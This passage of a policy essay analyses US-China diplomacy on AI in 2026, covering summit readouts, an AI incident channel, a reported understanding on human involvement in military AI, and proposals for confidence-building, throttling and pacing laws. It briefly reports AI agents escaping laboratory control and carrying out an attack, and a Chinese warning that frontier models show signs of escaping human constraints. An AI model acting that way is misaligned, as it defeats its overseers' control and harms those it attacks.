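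Both governments had agreed to base their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Wang said in his briefing that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". There is no sign that Washington accepted this definition, which would have required it to give up its aim of dominating AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the new dialogue by warning that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

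### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Chinese accounts do not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a more general remark, made by Xi alone, that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which here refers to the whole relationship, not just the nuclear balance. A longer Chinese version by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"),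 adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation. Neither version mentions military AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement on human control in the written statements released after the talks.

For now, Bessent's agreement is best treated as an oral understanding that one side has reported. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Much depends on what "major" and "involved" mean. Early in the war against Iran, American forces struck a target about every three minutes. A person could approve strikes at that rate without examining any of them closely.

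Trump also said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. At the same talks he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither Xinhua account mentions a session of the new AI dialogue, although the two sides had promised in the September texts to hold another exchange by then. The Korea Times had understood that exchange to be the presidents' own meeting.

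| Meeting | In writing from both governments | One government's account, or remarks only |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the summit readouts | China: agreement to start government talks on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | China: joint prevention of misuse. US: new name for AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing specific on AI | US: human involvement in major military operations. China: Xi's call for human control of AI |

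### What Chinese officials say about the danger

Chinese leaders now talk more openly about losing control of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

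An essay in a party journal indicates which views officials can safely express, though it is not policy. China's economic planning agency also announced practical steps on 3 November, promising faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, as ifeng reports in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

None of this means that Beijing wants to slow down. Its latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". She also notes that Chinese officials see AI as a danger to the party's hold on power as well as to international security. Standards written to protect the party might do little for international security. China has voiced concern about military AI since at least 2021, when it warned in a position paper that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation"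 and escalate conflicts.

Many people in China also doubt that Washington's interest in safety is sincere. Asia Times (2026) describes state media and commentators who said before the September summit that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. These were not official statements, and the first claim overstates China's position, since American models were still ahead. But the prediction about controls came true in the week of the Shenzhen summit, with the new American rule on rented chips.

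American officials had security reasons for that rule, but Bessent defended both the understanding on military AI and the need for an American lead in the same interview, calling that lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. A suspicious official in Beijing would have grounds to conclude that Washington wanted both countries to follow rules while it kept the chips for itself.

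Some Chinese scholars recommend cooperating despite this distrust. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. The center argues that neither country would benefit if small groups could use AI to make biological weapons. This is a promising subject for talks because both governments could reduce the danger without giving up anything they want.

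### Confidence-building measures and the problem of belief

Lonergan recommends judging the September agreements as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them avoid accidental war. She says the agreements are not arms control. They have no enforcement or verification, and they would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is a good precedent, since it worked for two navies that kept building ships.

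An AI channel has a difficulty that the navies mostly avoided. Two captains who nearly collide both know that it happened, but a government that suffers a cyberattack may not know whether the AI agent responsible escaped from a laboratory or was sent by a rival's spies. Suppose Beijing detects an attack that it considers equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and Washington uses the channel to say it was an accident. How much this helps depends on how often Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack. The following numbers are illustrative.

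- If Washington would report 90% of real accidents, and would also send a false report after 90% of deliberate attacks, Beijing learns nothing. The chance of a deliberate attack stays at 50%.
- If it would send a false report after only 30% of attacks, the chance falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.
- If the report must come with evidence that is hard to fake, so that false reports follow only 5% of attacks, the chance falls to about 5%.

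The channel would therefore be most useful if each side agreed in advance to send something the other could check, such as computer records of what the escaped system had done. This would be harder to agree to than a phone call, because the records might expose how a company trains its models or how badly it guards them. OpenAI would have been reluctant to give Beijing the records of its agents' attack in July. A government may also learn of an accident too late to report it. OpenAI's own leaders, for example, were slow to understand what had happened.

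In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) want a broader conversation. They accept that neither country is ready to slow down but think the two "still have plenty to talk about". One modest goal would be to agree on definitions. When news of the planned talks emerged in July, the analyst Paul Triolo expected officials to try to define a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. No agreement to limit frontier models could work without such a definition.

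Talks of this kind make competition safer without restraining it. They are worth having for that reason alone, because an accident that starts a war would be a disaster whichever country was ahead. But they do nothing about a system its own makers cannot control. They might do harm if leaders came to believe a hotline had dealt with that danger, much as Nitze worried in 1972 that Americans would think the arms race was over.

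### Threatening to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more ambitious proposal, that the United States and China agree on the pace of AI development. They expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want Washington to be ready to restrict China's access to technology if Beijing refuses a mutual deal.

The earlier example of two racing countries shows how such a threat might work. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, each country had to be 78% sure of the other's restraint before holding back. If throttling made racing worth one point less to China, holding back would be worth 5*q* − 2 to it and racing 2.7*q* − 1.2, where *q* is the chance that the United States holds back. China would then need to be only about 35% sure of American restraint (0.8 ÷ 2.3). The United States faces no such threat, so its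 own threshold would stay at 78%.

The threat also has to be conditional, because Chinese leaders gain nothing by agreeing if they expect Washington to restrict chips whatever they do. The November rule gave them more reason to expect this. Washington may also be losing leverage. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were many years behind. If he is right, the threat still has force, but it will weaken as they catch up. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

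Under this proposal, Washington would use pressure to get a deal that limits both countries. That distinguishes it from export controls meant to preserve an American lead. A tragic realist need not object to the pressure itself. The danger is that officials will prefer pressuring China to making a deal, since restricting China requires no sacrifice from American companies beyond lost sales.

### Slowing down at home first

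Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to stop work immediately. Such tools would be useful even to officials who hope never to need them.

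By early October the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development, as Salib notes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require leading American developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

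The wait is the most important part because it addresses AI that speeds up AI research, which a ceiling on training compute would limit only indirectly. It would also reduce the American lead, which most recent estimates put at four to eight months. If China kept its pace and each wait delayed American progress by its full length, two 90-day waits would set the United States back six months, enough to erase the whole lead on the lower estimate and three-quarters of it on the higher one. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models during the wait and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy.

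Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a small company can. But a small company would rarely build a model strong enough to trigger the wait, so that part of the plan would burden Anthropic and its largest rivals most.

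Amodei's plan is a mild form of unilateral restraint. It would bind American companies even if China did nothing similar. It could become mutual if Beijing wrote a comparable wait into the AI laws it has promised, which would resemble the matched nuclear cuts of 1991. Each government could read the other's law, but checking whether companies obeyed it would be much harder. Evaluators inside the laboratories might eventually help, if each side came to trust the other's evaluators.

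| Proposal | What the United States would give up | What China would give up | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measures (Lonergan) | Some secrecy about accidents | The same | Safer competition |
| Talks without a slowdown (Gewirtz and Sheehan) | Very little | Very little | Safer competition |
| Pacing backed by throttling (Salib) | Speed, and a permanent lead | Speed, or access to technology if it refuses | Mutual restraint sought by coercion |
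| Tools for pacing (employees' letter) | Nothing until governments use the tools | The same | Preparation for mutual restraint |
| Domestic pacing law (Amodei) | Speed, and possibly months of its lead | Nothing | Unilateral restraint that China could match |

By the same standard, the Lima statement and the reported understanding on military AI are narrow forms of mutual restraint on how the two countries use AI. The September dialogue and incident channel make competition safer. The November chip rule is coercion without an accompanying offer of an agreement.

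### Why sceptics expect no slowdown

The sceptics' simplest reason for doubting mutual restraint is that both governments have said they want to win. According to Lonergan, Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's five-year plan states a similar ambition more formally. Neither country's leaders have offered to limit their own frontier models. A government that believes Trump's claim would give up a lead only if it thought the danger was very great, and one that is behind would be accepting second place by agreeing to a limit.

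Political change in Washington makes American promises harder to believe. The Geneva talks did not outlast the administration that began them, and a new president could drop the incident channel just as easily. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting American politics as threats to what it calls a fragile détente. The real détente Ferguson hopes for would require both governments to treat AI as more than one item in a trade negotiation.

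The companies' calls for a slowdown are a weaker answer to the sceptics than they may seem. Amodei wants Congress to act, but the administration has resisted far weaker rules, and a White House adviser has criticised his plan. Companies could slow down together without a law, but each would have to trust its competitors, and investors have spent heavily because they expect better models.

The sceptics may still be too confident about the longer term. The title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either." AI was missing from the American account of the May summit, but four months later both governments put a dialogue and an incident channel in writing. Qiushi's warning would also have been surprising a few years ago. Détente began with small agreements too, but the superpowers took nine years to get from the test ban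 to the first limits on their missiles, and governments may have less time than that with AI.

For the coming months, the evidence supports the sceptics. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to settle two unfinished matters there, a set of tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
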